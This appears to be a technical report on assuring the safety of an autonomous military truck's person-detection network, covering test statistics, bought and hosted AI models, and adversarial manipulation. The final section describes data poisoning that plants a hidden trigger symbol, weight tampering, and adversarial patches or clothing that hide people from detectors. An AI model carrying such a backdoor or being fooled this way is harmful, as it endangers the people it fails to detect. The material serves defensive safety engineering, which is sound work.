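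3,000 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.5) = 3,000 ÷ 50.5 ≈ 59

With 59 clean trials, the team can claim only that the miss rate is below about 5%, instead of 0.1%. The team needs more clips, because longer clips would barely help. Even with a million frames per clip, the effective number of trials could not exceed 30 ÷ 0.5 = 60.

If a test produces no misses, the team also cannot measure the correlation, because it has no misses to compare. The safest rule is to count each encounter as one trial, however many frames it contains. Even then, 3,000 encounters with the same ten soldiers on the same sunny afternoon provide far less evidence than 3,000 independent trials.

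### When the test does not match the base

A test also has to match the operational profile. Suppose the network misses one standing person in 100,000 and one crouching person in 100. If one encounter in 500 involves a crouching person, the overall miss rate is:

0.998 × 0.00001 + 0.002 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00003

Suppose the base opens a repair yard beside the road, and one encounter in 20 now involves someone crouching. The overall failure rate rises to about 0.0005, 17 times higher, although the network has not changed. Even a careful estimate made before the yard opened would be far too low.

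Distribution shift is worse when the new conditions were missing from the test. A test with no misses in dry weather gives no information about snow, so in the worst case the network misses everyone it meets in snow. To support a claim of 5 misses per million encounters, the team would have to know that untested conditions account for fewer than 5 encounters in a million, and one snowy day a year accounts for about 2,700.

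Conventional software has the same problem. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) pointed out that engineers can predict operational reliability only from test cases that statistically represent operational use, and that nobody knew how to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another.

Retraining sets the count back to zero, because the trials were evidence about the old weights. Littlewood and Strigini make a similar point about repairs to ordinary code. There is no limit to how much less reliable a bad fix can make the software, and they see no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the software for a long time without a failure caused by it. The truck's team can replay recorded encounters through a new network overnight, which is much cheaper than staging them again. But the team needs new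 recordings if the developers used the old ones to improve the network.

### The 1993 arguments against testing for very low rates

Two papers from 1993 remain the standard case against proving extremely low failure rates by testing. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure in a ten-hour mission. Its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so engineers who tested 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure, and one failure is too few for a reliable estimate.

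Butler and Finelli of NASA also examined two apparent solutions to this problem. One is reliability growth modelling, in which engineers record how the failure rate falls as they remove bugs and extrapolate the curve. Butler and Finelli fitted such a curve to an experimental program whose failure probability per input had dropped from 0.98 to 0.0008. To reach the target, the programmers would have had to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would have taken about 340,000 years. The extrapolation is even less reliable for a neural network, because each round of retraining can create new errors.

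Engineers can also try to avoid long tests by using redundant programs, but they then need to know how often the programs fail together. If three programs each failed on one in a million inputs, independently of one another, their majority vote would fail on about three in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson had programmers write 27 versions of the same program and ran them on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Tests may not reveal such joint failures. If two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, engineers could run them for 100 years and would most likely never see it happen. Butler and Finelli conclude that engineers have to measure joint failures directly, which again requires impractically long tests.

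Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by asking what a reasonable person should believe after a clean test. They use Bayesian statistics, in which someone starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it as evidence arrives. For an observer who starts with no information, the probability of surviving a further period t after a failure-free period t₀ is:

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. An observer therefore needs to see a billion hours without failure to have an even chance of another billion without failure. For the truck, 3,000 encounters without a failure give a 3,000 ÷ 3,200 chance, about 94%, of no failure in the next 200. A 6% chance of hitting somebody during one truck's life is in the Probable range.

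They also considered whether a good development method could fill the gap. If a method has produced n sufficiently reliable products in n attempts, and the observer began with no opinion of it, the chance that the next product will also succeed is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After eight successes in eight attempts, the chance of another is only 90%.

### How far these arguments apply to the truck

Both papers were about extremely low failure rates. Butler and Finelli used "ultrareliability" only for rates below 10⁻⁷ failures per hour. The truck's limit for Remote, 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, is in that range. Supporting a claim that the truck meets this limit would take 60 million hours of ordinary driving without a collision, or about 6,800 years.

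But the truck meets a person only once every 100 hours, so the team can stage the encounters and skip the empty road in between. At one encounter a minute, 600,000 encounters take 10,000 hours, or about six weeks of continuous testing with ten trucks. Butler and Finelli allow for this exception. They calculate that a system with one input a month could be tested to their target in 16 days if each test took a tenth of a second, but they warn that slow systems usually take longer to test and that someone has to check every answer.

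The shortcut does not work for the truck's other Catastrophic hazard, braking hard for a shadow when another vehicle is close behind. A shadow can trigger braking at any moment on an empty road, so the team needs long recordings of empty roads as well as staged encounters.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complain that many people credit their 1993 work with a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand, which they never proposed. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and the budget. They also object to engineers who use their argument to justify not quantifying reliability. They think it is useful for everyone to know when the evidence for a flight control system is too weak to support 10⁻⁹.

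In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014), of the British defence laboratory Dstl, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, although probably not in all. Standards are therefore unlikely to require it, so a team that only follows the standard may miss chances to reduce risk. However, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general functional safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its strictest integrity level, with the caveat that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

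### Starting from an earlier belief

Conservative Bayesian inference is meant to use earlier evidence without exaggerating it. The team commits to one statement about the miss rate, such as "we are 90% sure that the rate is no more than one in a million", instead of describing its full beliefs. The calculation then uses the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with that statement.

Let θ be the team's initial confidence that the rate is at most ε, and let b be the higher rate it needs to rule out. In the worst case, a good network has a rate of exactly ε, and a bad one has a rate only just above b, which makes it as hard as possible to detect. After n clean trials, the team's confidence that the rate is at most b is at least:

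θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

For the truck, b is 5 in a million. If the team starts 90% sure that the failure rate is at most one in a million, it needs about 187,000 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is at most b, compared with 600,000 under the first formula. If it starts only 50% sure, it needs about 736,000, more than the first formula requires with no prior belief.

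So the method helps only a team that already has strong evidence, and the truck's team has no obvious source of it. A record of eight similar networks with miss rates below one in a million would justify 90%, but establishing each of those rates would have taken about 3 million clean trials. For ordinary code, Littlewood and Strigini suggest treating careful development as evidence that a program may be perfect. Nobody could credibly claim perfection for a network that detects people outdoors. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, also find that the necessary prior knowledge is hard to gather for machine learning.

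### Dividing the inputs into cells

Dong and colleagues propose a different approach for networks that classify inputs. They want to estimate the probability that the network will misclassify the next random input, which they call λ. Their reliability assessment model has four steps:

1. Divide all possible inputs into small cells, so small that every input in a cell should have the same correct label.
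2. Estimate from operational data how likely the next input is to fall in each cell.
3. Test many slightly different inputs in each cell and record the share that the network gets wrong.
4. Multiply the two figures for each cell and add up the results: λ = Σ Opᵢ × λᵢ, where Opᵢ is the probability of cell i and λᵢ is the error rate inside it.

The model gives more weight to errors in common situations and uses many test inputs around each original example. The researchers first tried it on three artificial data sets, in which the network has to assign each point on a square to one of two classes.

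| Data set | Error on ordinary test points | Estimated λ | Upper bound at 97.5% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 1.8% | 0.489% | 0.490% |
| Sparse data | 8.0% | 0.829% | 0.832% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.525% | 0.525% |

Dong and colleagues attribute the lower estimates to the networks' robustness. But if the test points follow the operational profile, the ordinary test error is itself an estimate of λ. It is therefore worrying that the estimate on the sparse data is ten times lower than the test error, especially as the upper bound is also about ten times lower.

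One possible explanation is how the model treats cells that contain no data. These cells have no labels, so the model treats the network's most common answer in each cell as correct. If the network is consistently wrong throughout an empty cell, the model counts it as right. The researchers acknowledge that this is a strong assumption for a network that performs very badly in some regions. A soldier in a rain poncho could well fall in such a region.

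Pictures have far too many cells to test them all, so the researchers use a second network to compress each picture into a few numbers, estimate the operational profile from those, and test a random sample of cells. On one set of small photographs, each cell took about 6.7 seconds. They also tried the method on a simulated underwater vehicle and on a real wheeled robot that recognises five kinds of traffic sign. For the robot, training on deliberately altered pictures cut the average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81. According to the estimates, such training can harm reliability when it lowers accuracy too much.

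These studies show that a team can run the calculation on real camera pictures, but they address only part of the truck's problem. The model covers classification but not locating objects, tracking them or detecting them in time. In the underwater study, the researchers also removed pictures with more than one labelled object, which would exclude a crowd at shift change. The truck's team could use the model to compare networks and find weak cells, but the team should not enter the upper bound in the hazard record as if that bound covered every source of error.

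### Looking where failures are likely

Importance sampling reduces the number of trials needed by testing rare, difficult situations more often than they occur in service. To correct for this, the tester weights each miss by its situation's frequency in service divided by its frequency in the test.

Suppose the team stages 10,000 encounters, half of them with crouching people, but only one encounter in 500 in service involves a crouching person. Each miss of a crouching person then has a weight of 0.002 ÷ 0.5 = 0.004. If the network misses ten crouching people and nobody else, the estimated overall miss rate is 10 × 0.004 ÷ 10,000, or 4 in a million. The team would have needed about 2.5 million ordinary encounters to see ten such misses.

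The estimate meets the target, but the team cannot yet claim that the network does. The team has tested only 5,000 standing people, and 5,000 trials without a miss support a miss rate below 6 in 10,000, a limit 120 times the target. Importance sampling quickly estimates the size of a known weakness, but it doesn't rule out a small weakness in the situations the team tested less, which make up almost all encounters on the base.

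Multilevel splitting is a related method for simulators that approaches a rare miss in stages. The team simulates 1,000 pictures, keeps the tenth with the lowest scores, generates variations of them that score at least as low, and repeats. If one picture in ten passes each stage, six stages reach a probability of 0.1⁶, or one in a million, with about 6,000 pictures. Random sampling would need around 19 million to match the precision that splitting achieves under ideal conditions. Dong and colleagues use a version of this method to estimate the error rate inside a cell. The method works best when the score falls gradually as a scene gets harder. If the network detects a person confidently in one picture and fails completely in the next, the intermediate stages do not guide the search towards the failure.

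### What simulation can add

Even 30 billion encounters look possible in a simulator. Dong and colleagues used a detection network that can process up to 100 pictures a second. At that speed, with 12 pictures per encounter, 1,000 computers would finish in about six weeks, not counting the time to draw the pictures.

The main uncertainty is then whether the simulated people look enough like real ones. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible, but that doubts about the test equipment and the automatic checking of answers had become more important. If the team is 90% sure that the simulator represents the base well enough, clean simulated trials alone cannot raise its confidence in the truck above about 90%, however many it runs.

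Dong and colleagues consider simulation necessary but require engineers to justify its realism, cover enough scenarios and do some testing in the real world. The truck's team could restage 1,000 real encounters in the simulator and check whether the network misses the same people there as it did on the road. If the network missed 20 people on the road and only two of them in the simulator, the simulator would be leaving out whatever made the other 18 hard to detect.

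### The Pentagon's 2025 guidebook

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) states that comprehensive testing in the traditional sense is no longer feasible for many AI components. The reasons it gives include unpredictable outputs, sensitivity to small changes in input and the complex way outputs depend on training data. These properties, together with rapid changes to the systems, make it harder for government test teams to generalise from particular tests.

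Its remedies include involving testers early in development and using formal methods alongside physical tests. For the truck, the most useful remedy is to have testers check both that a requirement is testable in principle and that they can build a workable test programme for it, as the Department of Defense wants. "Miss fewer than one person in 10 billion" is clear and testable in principle, but no workable test programme exists for it. If testers see that requirement early, the designers still have time to add a fence or a scanner.

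The February 2025 text is a first release, and the department left a fuller discussion of testing's role in risk management and safety engineering to later releases. A safety lead can use the text to plan tests but still has to work out which probability level the results support.

### Checking estimates against what happens

Any method of estimating a miss rate needs to be checked against later results. For ordinary software, Littlewood and Strigini report some experience in realistic industrial conditions where later use confirmed the predictions from tests. For neural networks, D'Amour and colleagues' experiments with pixelated pictures give reason for caution about such predictions.

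The truck's team could run its own check by estimating the miss rate from recordings made between January and June, writing the figure down, and then counting the misses between July and December. If the estimate was 2 in 1,000 and the team recorded 10,000 encounters in the second period, it should expect about 20 misses, usually between 11 and 29. Sixty misses would show that the estimate was wrong, probably because the people or conditions had changed.

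This check works only for fairly high miss rates. At the truck's target of 5 in a million, the team should expect 0.05 misses in 10,000 encounters, so it would very likely see none even if the true rate were twice as high. Butler and Finelli warn that a model that predicts moderate failure rates accurately may not be accurate for very low ones.

### Which levels testing can reach

For a truck with 200 encounters in its life, a few weeks of staged trials can support a probability level of Probable, and a larger programme of 60,000 encounters can support Occasional. MIL-STD-882E rates a Catastrophic hazard as High risk at both levels. Lowering the risk to Serious requires a level of Remote, which takes about 600,000 independent encounters without a failure in representative conditions. A well-funded programme could stage that many, but it would struggle to find enough different people, seasons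 and weather for the encounters to count as independent.

Showing that failure is Improbable would take 600 million encounters, which is out of reach for real trials of the network alone. Service won't provide enough encounters either, because the whole fleet of 50 trucks will have only 10,000. If all of them go well, the team can claim a lifetime probability of failure below about 6% per truck, which is still Probable. On the busier base, with 10,000 encounters per truck, showing even Remote would take 30 million encounters.

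Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* calls the reliability levels that engineers can justify scientifically "relatively modest", and the truck's figures are consistent with that. If the team has 6,000 clean encounters and no other evidence, it should record the hazard as Probable and the risk as High, however good the network seems. It can then spend its money on the fence, with which the same 6,000 trials would come close to supporting a rating of Remote.

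## Accepting a commercial pretrained model

The company that builds the truck may adapt a pretrained model, which another firm has already trained on a large general collection of data, because this is usually cheaper than training a network from scratch. Suppose the company downloads a vision model that detects people, vehicles and animals, then fine-tunes it (trains it further) on 20,000 pictures from the base. Suppose the base also rents access to a large language model that runs on its vendor's computers. A dispatcher types "medical supplies to warehouse 6 before noon", and the model drafts a route for the truck. The truck's team did not build either model and has no records of how the vendors trained them.

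### What the rules require for bought software

In MIL-STD-882E, a non-developmental item (NDI) is anything a programme uses but did not develop. This includes commercial off-the-shelf products, which need no modifications unique to the government. The Department of Defense counts both as software, so a commercial model needs a control category, a software criticality index (SwCI) and level-of-rigor tasks. If the vendor of an SwCI 1 model withholds records that a task requires, the task stays incomplete and the model's contribution to risk is High.

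An appendix to the Department of Defense's *Joint Software Systems Safety Engineering Handbook* (2010) warns buyers that bought software often looks cheap only because nobody has yet paid for the usual safety work. Vendors tend to supply little documentation, so the appendix advises analysing the product as thoroughly as possible from the outside, as a "black box". It says that simply trusting the product "virtually guarantees that a hazard will occur" at some point in the system's life.

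Under the same appendix, a commercial product becomes developed software when a developer modifies it, and it must then meet all the requirements for developed software. A product that its vendor modifies stays commercial only if the vendor offers the new version to everyone. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so the truck's vision model would count as developed software. So would a version of the language model that its vendor made only for the Army.

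The company must therefore complete a full set of tasks for the vision model but has records only of its own fine-tuning. It can propose substitute tasks, but JS-SSA requires the government buyer to approve any tailoring and the reasons for it. More programmes are likely to face this problem. Mutuel lists faster buying of off-the-shelf systems among the pressures on Army safety certification, and non-developmental items among the topics for its rule revisions.

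The handbook's appendix also gives an example of how to score candidate products. The team rates confidence, influence and complexity, multiplies the three scores and divides by 125, so three scores of 4 give 64 ÷ 125, or about 51%. The department calls the result a "measure of success", but it is not the probability that the product will operate safely. A popular, well-documented model could score well and still fail to detect crouching mechanics.

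### Testing and containing a model from the outside

A buyer without development records has four main ways to reduce the risk. They work very differently for the two models.

| Approach | Vision model | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box tests | Staged encounters with people | Thousands of delivery requests, each repeated because the answers can vary |
| Service history | Mostly from other uses, such as sorting photographs | Mostly from office work |
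| Wrapper (ordinary code that checks what goes in and comes out) | Can reject a frozen picture or a late output, but not a wrong "road clear" | Can reject any route that leaves the approved roads |
| Separation from critical functions | Not possible while the model commands the stop | Possible, because the model only needs to produce a draft |

Buying a model doesn't reduce the number of tests needed. Without a second safeguard, the vision model would still need about 600,000 failure-free encounters to support a rating of Remote. For the language model, 3,000 independent requests without a dangerous route would support a dangerous-route rate below one in 1,000. If the fleet drove 500 routes a day, a rate of one in 1,000 would mean a dangerous route every two days on average.

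Service history gives only "some clues", according to the Department of Defense, and its value depends on how well it applies to the new system. Millions of people may have used the vision model to sort photographs, but few of them would have noticed or reported a missed person. Records from another truck operator would be much more useful if they covered the same weights, similar roads and a known number of encounters. If the model were then fine-tuned, even those records would be for a different model.

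A wrapper is much more effective for the language model, because ordinary code can check a route:

1. The model has to return a list of numbered road segments in a fixed format.
2. The code checks that each segment is on the approved list, is open at that hour and connects to the next.
3. The code takes speed limits from its own table and ignores any the model suggests.
4. If a check fails or no answer arrives, the truck stays parked until the dispatcher chooses a standard route.

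The route checker is now safety-critical, but engineers wrote it line by line and can complete every level-of-rigor task for it. If the truck can safely drive any route the checker accepts, the team can argue for putting the language model in category 5, "no safety impact". The argument fails if safety depends on something missing from the checker's data, such as a parade that nobody has entered in the list of closures. The dispatcher also has to confirm the destination, because a valid route to the wrong warehouse would pass every check.

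A similar wrapper cannot make the vision model safe, because it would have to detect people itself to check whether "road clear" was correct. The team needs an independent sensor, such as the laser scanner, and has to show that this sensor works when the vision model fails.

### Undisclosed data and no fixed purpose

Vendors often keep their training data secret, so the team can check its own 20,000 pictures for gaps and wrong labels, but not the millions used to train the original model. It also cannot tell whether the vendor trained the model on a public test set, which would make a high score on that set almost meaningless. The team should therefore test with new recordings from the base that it has never sent to the vendor.

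The Department of Defense tells buyers to find out which operating environment a product was designed for and compare it with their own. A general-purpose model may not have been designed for a particular environment. Its vendor may describe it as suitable for "image understanding", which could mean anything from reading receipts to detecting pedestrians.

Unneeded abilities can also be dangerous. The handbook describes a Navy programme that kept an operating system's file editor so that maintenance staff could install updates. Sailors discovered the editor and used it to fix problems, and one of their fixes overrode a safety interlock and could have caused an accidental weapon launch. Engineers can often remove such a function from ordinary software by not loading its module. A language model has no separate module for writing code or giving medical advice, so the team has to limit what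 the model can access. The route-drafting model should have no connection to the truck and no permission to edit the list of approved roads.

### Fine-tuning and shared base models

Like any retraining, fine-tuning can damage abilities the buyer wanted to keep. For example, if the company fine-tunes the vision model on summer pictures, the model may get worse at detecting people in snow.

Developers can reduce this problem by mixing some of the original training pictures with the new ones, but the company does not have the originals. It can collect its own winter pictures or penalise large changes to the weights by minimising:

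L(w) + λ‖w − w₀‖²

Here L(w) is the error on the new pictures, w₀ is the original weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A large λ keeps the model close to the original but limits what it learns about the base. Even a small change in the weights can affect how the model performs in snow. The team should therefore test the original and the fine-tuned model on the same pictures, including conditions missing from the new training data.

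A flaw in a popular base model can also reach many products. If the truck has two detectors from different suppliers, and both suppliers fine-tuned the same base model, the detectors may miss the same people, which would remove much of the benefit of having two. The team should ask each supplier which base model it used before treating the detectors as independent. For the same reason, a second language model may be a poor check on the first one's routes.

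An installation's trucks, forklifts and gate cameras could all have the same flaw if they were built on the same pretrained model. With a list of the pretrained model each system uses, the safety office would know which systems to check when somebody finds a flaw. Each system would still need its own test, because fine-tuning may have removed the flaw from one and made it worse in another.

### Hosted models that change without notice

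The company can install the vision model's weights on the truck and keep them unchanged. The language model runs on the vendor's computers, so the vendor can replace the weights, change the system prompt or add a filter without changing the model's name.

When a supplier won't announce changes, the Department of Defense suggests comparing copies of the software files, which shows that something has changed but not what. A team using a hosted model has no files to compare, but it can send the same test requests every morning and check whether the share of bad routes has risen. If a change spoils one route in 100, a set of 100 independent requests has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of including at least one bad route, and a set of 300 has a 95% chance. If the change spoils one route in 1,000, even 300 requests have only a 26% chance.

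*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by staff of the Pentagon's AI office, argues that confidence in an AI system must depend on continued checks after it enters service. It calls for repeating validation at regular intervals or after particular events. Validating after an event works only if the vendor tells the team about the event.

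Hosting also conflicts with MIL-STD-882E. The standard requires the government to keep the configuration that supported each decision to accept risk, but a vendor that sells access to a model does not normally hand over its weights. This is another reason to have the route checker, rather than the language model, prevent dangerous routes.

### What a vendor's evidence proves

| Evidence from the vendor | What it can support | What the programme still has to show |
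|---|---|---|
| Model documentation | Intended uses, known weaknesses and general types of training data | That the description is accurate and fits the truck |
| Evaluation results | Performance of one version on the vendor's tests | Performance on the base, with the truck's camera |
| Version pinning, a promise to keep a named version unchanged | That the team tests and uses the same hosted model | That this version is safe, and what will replace it when the vendor retires it |
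| A digital fingerprint of the weights file | That the truck has the same file the vendor released | How well the weights work |

Suppose the vendor reports that its vision model detects 99% of people in street scenes. The test may have included few soldiers, and camouflage is meant to make people hard to see. The vendor also measured detection per image, while the truck's target is per encounter. The result is a good reason to try the model, but it is weak evidence of the probability of a collision.

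Version pinning is the most useful promise a hosted-model vendor can make. The contract should also require the vendor to give notice before retiring a version, early enough for the programme to repeat its tests on the replacement. The documentation may list prohibited uses, which the programme should compare with its plans before signing.

### The court rulings on Anthropic

A dispute over permitted uses led to two conflicting court rulings in 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On 27 February and 3 March, the government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing business with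 it, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The order calls the government's record justifying these actions "slim".

Two courts heard the challenges because the Pentagon had used two different laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. In August, the California judge found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation made under the other law by two votes to one. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the majority held that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing authorised national-security functions.

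Anthropic's lawyer argued that the Pentagon could decline to buy a model that failed to meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The company also said the government was shutting it out for disagreeing. After losing the appeal, it said it was considering all options, including further review, according to Huamani.

These rulings concern the government's legal powers, not how safely a model works. A court can find a fear reasonable without evidence that the vendor has altered a model, and it can rule for a vendor that is able to alter one. A safety assessor has to establish who can change each model and what happens if they do. The vision model's vendor cannot alter the file on the truck unless the programme installs an update, though it may have built in unwanted behaviour before delivery. The language model's vendor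 could change its answers at any time, make it refuse some requests or end the service.

If the model refuses a request, the truck should stay parked, just as it should when the connection is lost. The team can test this by disconnecting the model mid-shift. The government can also force a change of model, since the appeals ruling allows the Pentagon to bar Claude from its work. The team should keep its test requests and recordings so it can quickly test a replacement.

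### Downloadable weights and a model's origin

Downloadable weights have a safety advantage over a hosted model, whatever their country of origin, because the team can test them offline and keep an exact copy that the vendor can't change. But ordinary tests are unlikely to find behaviour that someone has trained a model to show only in rare circumstances, so the team still needs to know who developed the model, even if it tests well.

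A model's origin can affect how long the programme keeps it, because the government may bar a developer's products, as it did with Anthropic's. Origin does not change the model's control category or its measured miss rate. The supplier's address is not enough to establish origin, since a supplier in Ohio may have fine-tuned a base model from another country. The contract should therefore require the supplier to name the base model, its version and its developer. If the government later bars that base model, the company will have to fine-tune another one and repeat the tests.

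## Treating deliberate manipulation as a safety hazard, a security threat or both

So far, the truck's network has missed people because of gaps in its training data, bad weather or chance. An attacker could also deliberately make it miss them. The person in front of the truck is in the same danger either way, and the base does not intend the collision even if the attacker does. A safety engineer could still argue that sabotage is outside MIL-STD-882E, because the standard defines a mishap as an unintended event. Kapusta and colleagues avoid the argument by defining a mishap as an event that results in harm, without mentioning intent.

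### How an opponent can cause an error

An adversarial input is an object or signal that someone has altered to cause an error in a learned component, such as clothing printed with a pattern, a road sign with a sticker on it or a false signal sent to a sensor. The attacker does not modify the network itself.

Data poisoning happens earlier, when someone corrupts the training pictures or labels so that the network learns the wrong thing. Lewis (2019) warned in *AI Safety*, an action plan for the US Navy, that an adversary could build hidden features into a system this way. The truck's network might, for example, detect everyone except people near a particular symbol. Even 600,000 clean encounters without the symbol would provide no evidence about that behaviour.

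Someone could also tamper with the finished model's weights. A digital fingerprint of the file reveals any change made after the team recorded the fingerprint, but not an earlier one.

### Attacks in the laboratory and on the road

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs could consistently fool a production car's sign-recognition system in real driving. Later work suggests that such attacks often, but not always, fail outside the laboratory.

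*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports the broadest road test. The researchers tried three published attacks for hiding stop signs and speed limit signs from four popular car models. They ran each of 30 combinations three times, at 5 miles per hour on sunny afternoons. The attack never worked in 28 of the combinations, and the overall success rate was 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% against networks the attackers had not designed the signs for.

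The other two combinations worked in every run, both against the stop-sign detection of the same car model. One used an attack whose inventors had reported a success rate below 20%, so laboratory figures can also understate the danger to a particular vehicle. Three runs are very few, because an attack that works 63% of the time still has a 5% chance of failing three times in a row.

Memory may explain why many of the attacks failed. Three of the four car models kept a detected sign in memory until the car had passed it, so the attacker had to hide the sign throughout the approach. The truck could also keep detected people in memory, but only briefly, because people move. Memory makes the opposite attack easier, however, since a single false detection of a person would be enough to stop the truck.

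Printing also weakens an attack. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), patterns digitally added to images cut detectors' average confidence from 0.97 to 0.66, but printed versions cut it only to 0.90. The printer changed the colour of more than 99% of the pixels.

A patch's success also depends on the camera's distance and angle. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, attached printed patches to seven objects, including three road signs, and photographed them from many positions. The patches fooled an image classifier in 45% of pictures. From less than a metre away, they worked in 63% of pictures taken almost head-on but only 0.2% of those taken at angles above 45 degrees. Pasting the patch into pictures by computer, a common shortcut, had given a predicted success rate of about 60% at those angles. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical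 Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, likewise found that the arrangement that worked best on a computer was not the best outdoors.

Clothing that covers most of the body seems more reliable than a single patch. In *AdvTiles*, Wang, Long and colleagues (2026) made clothing that resembles ordinary camouflage. In real scenes, it hid the wearer from a detector more than 90% of the time at most viewing angles, while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect. Several of the researchers work at the Chinese Academy of Military Science, so interest in such clothing is partly military.

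In the computer tests, the attack's success rate fell from 96% at 3 metres to 61% at 9 metres. The truck needs 7.5 metres to react and stop, so the attack would be weaker at the distances where the truck must detect a person to stop in time. But clothing designed to fool one detector also worked against three others between 63% and 97% of the time, so keeping the weights of the truck's detector secret would give only partial protection.

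*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) describes a test closer to the truck's situation. A car approached a standing pedestrian at about 7 kilometres per hour while a phone inside filmed the printed patch on the pedestrian's chest. The researchers measured the longest unbroken period that the detector missed the pedestrian. The truck's team should use this measure as well as the share of pictures, because a brief detection early in the approach may be enough to stop the truck.

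Testers are unlikely to find these weaknesses by chance. In *Off the Rails* (2026), a randomly textured patch had no systematic effect on four driving models, but a patch designed to cause collisions succeeded against all four on one recorded drive. Over many drives, the designed patch had little effect on one model but raised another's rate of dangerously close approaches from 4.9% to 22.8%. These were benchmark tests, not road tests, but they show why adding random patterns to the truck's test pictures would not be enough.

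### Clothing that hides people by accident

Ordinary clothing can have the same effect. Kidd and Spivey (2024), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested three 2023 car models at 25 miles per hour with an adult dummy crossing the road. Two models never slowed when the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs, according to *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) by IIHS, the US insurers' road safety institute. Road workers wear similar strips so that drivers will see them. The third model avoided the dummy in all but one run.

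The American motoring association AAA tested four newer cars for *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025). Each car approached a dummy at night, five times with the dummy in standard clothing and five times with it in high-visibility clothing.

| Car | Collisions avoided, standard clothing | Collisions avoided, high-visibility clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
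| Toyota Camry | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| All four | 12 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

The totals are almost the same, but the Honda did not respond at all to the high-visibility clothing. Five runs are too few to measure any one car's performance precisely, and these cars' sensors may differ from the truck's. The results are still a good reason to test the truck with every kind of work clothing on the base.

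If the truck's network misses people wearing reflective strips, that is a safety matter, because nobody intended harm and the team can calculate a probability. They can count how many staff wear the strips and measure how often the network misses them.

### Why an attack has no stable failure rate

The probability that a deliberate attack causes a collision during a truck's life is roughly a × s, where a is the chance that somebody tries and s is the chance that the attempt causes a collision. The team can estimate s with tests, but a depends on an opponent's aims and opportunities.

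Suppose s is 0.9. If one truck in 1,000 faces an attempt during its life, the probability is 9 × 10⁻⁴, which is Remote, and the risk is Serious. If one truck in 100 does, the probability is 9 × 10⁻³, which is Occasional, and the risk is High. The rating therefore depends on a guess about how often the opponent will make an attempt. Years without an attack would be weak evidence for the lower figure if somebody then published a working pattern.

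An attacker can also wait for dusk or for a day when the laser scanner is broken, so a success rate measured in average conditions may be too low. The same clothing could work against all 50 trucks, so several collisions might happen in one week.

Security specialists rate risk differently, by considering who might attack and with what skill, which vulnerabilities the attacker could use, and what the consequences would be. A security rating of "likely" is usually a judgement about an opponent, so the safety team cannot directly convert it into level B on the MIL-STD-882E scale. In the US military, an authorizing official decides whether to accept the cybersecurity risk, and a separate risk acceptance authority decides whether to accept the safety risk.

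### How a marking can fall between two teams

Suppose visitors to the base receive jackets with a printed pattern that hides them from the truck's camera. The cybersecurity testers look for ways into the truck's software and find none, but the pattern works without a break-in. The safety team tests the network on people in the usual uniforms and work clothes, and it performs well. The truck could still hit a visitor, even though both teams have done their normal jobs.

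Kapusta and colleagues describe a similar gap with a hypothetical robot. Its penetration testers check only familiar software weaknesses, a safety board checks its mechanical reliability, and neither considers that a manipulated picture could make the robot move dangerously. A third group might even be responsible for the jacket, because Mutuel's diagram of the traditional specialisms places threats under survivability, separately from cybersecurity.

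| Manipulation | What ordinary security checks might find | What ordinary safety tests might find |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern on clothing | Nothing, because nobody accessed the computer | The problem, but only if a tester wears the clothing |
| Corrupted training data | Unauthorised changes to files, but not bad pictures from an approved supplier | Widespread errors, but probably not one that needs a rare symbol |
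| Tampered weights | A file that no longer matches its fingerprint | Widespread errors, but probably not one that needs a rare symbol |

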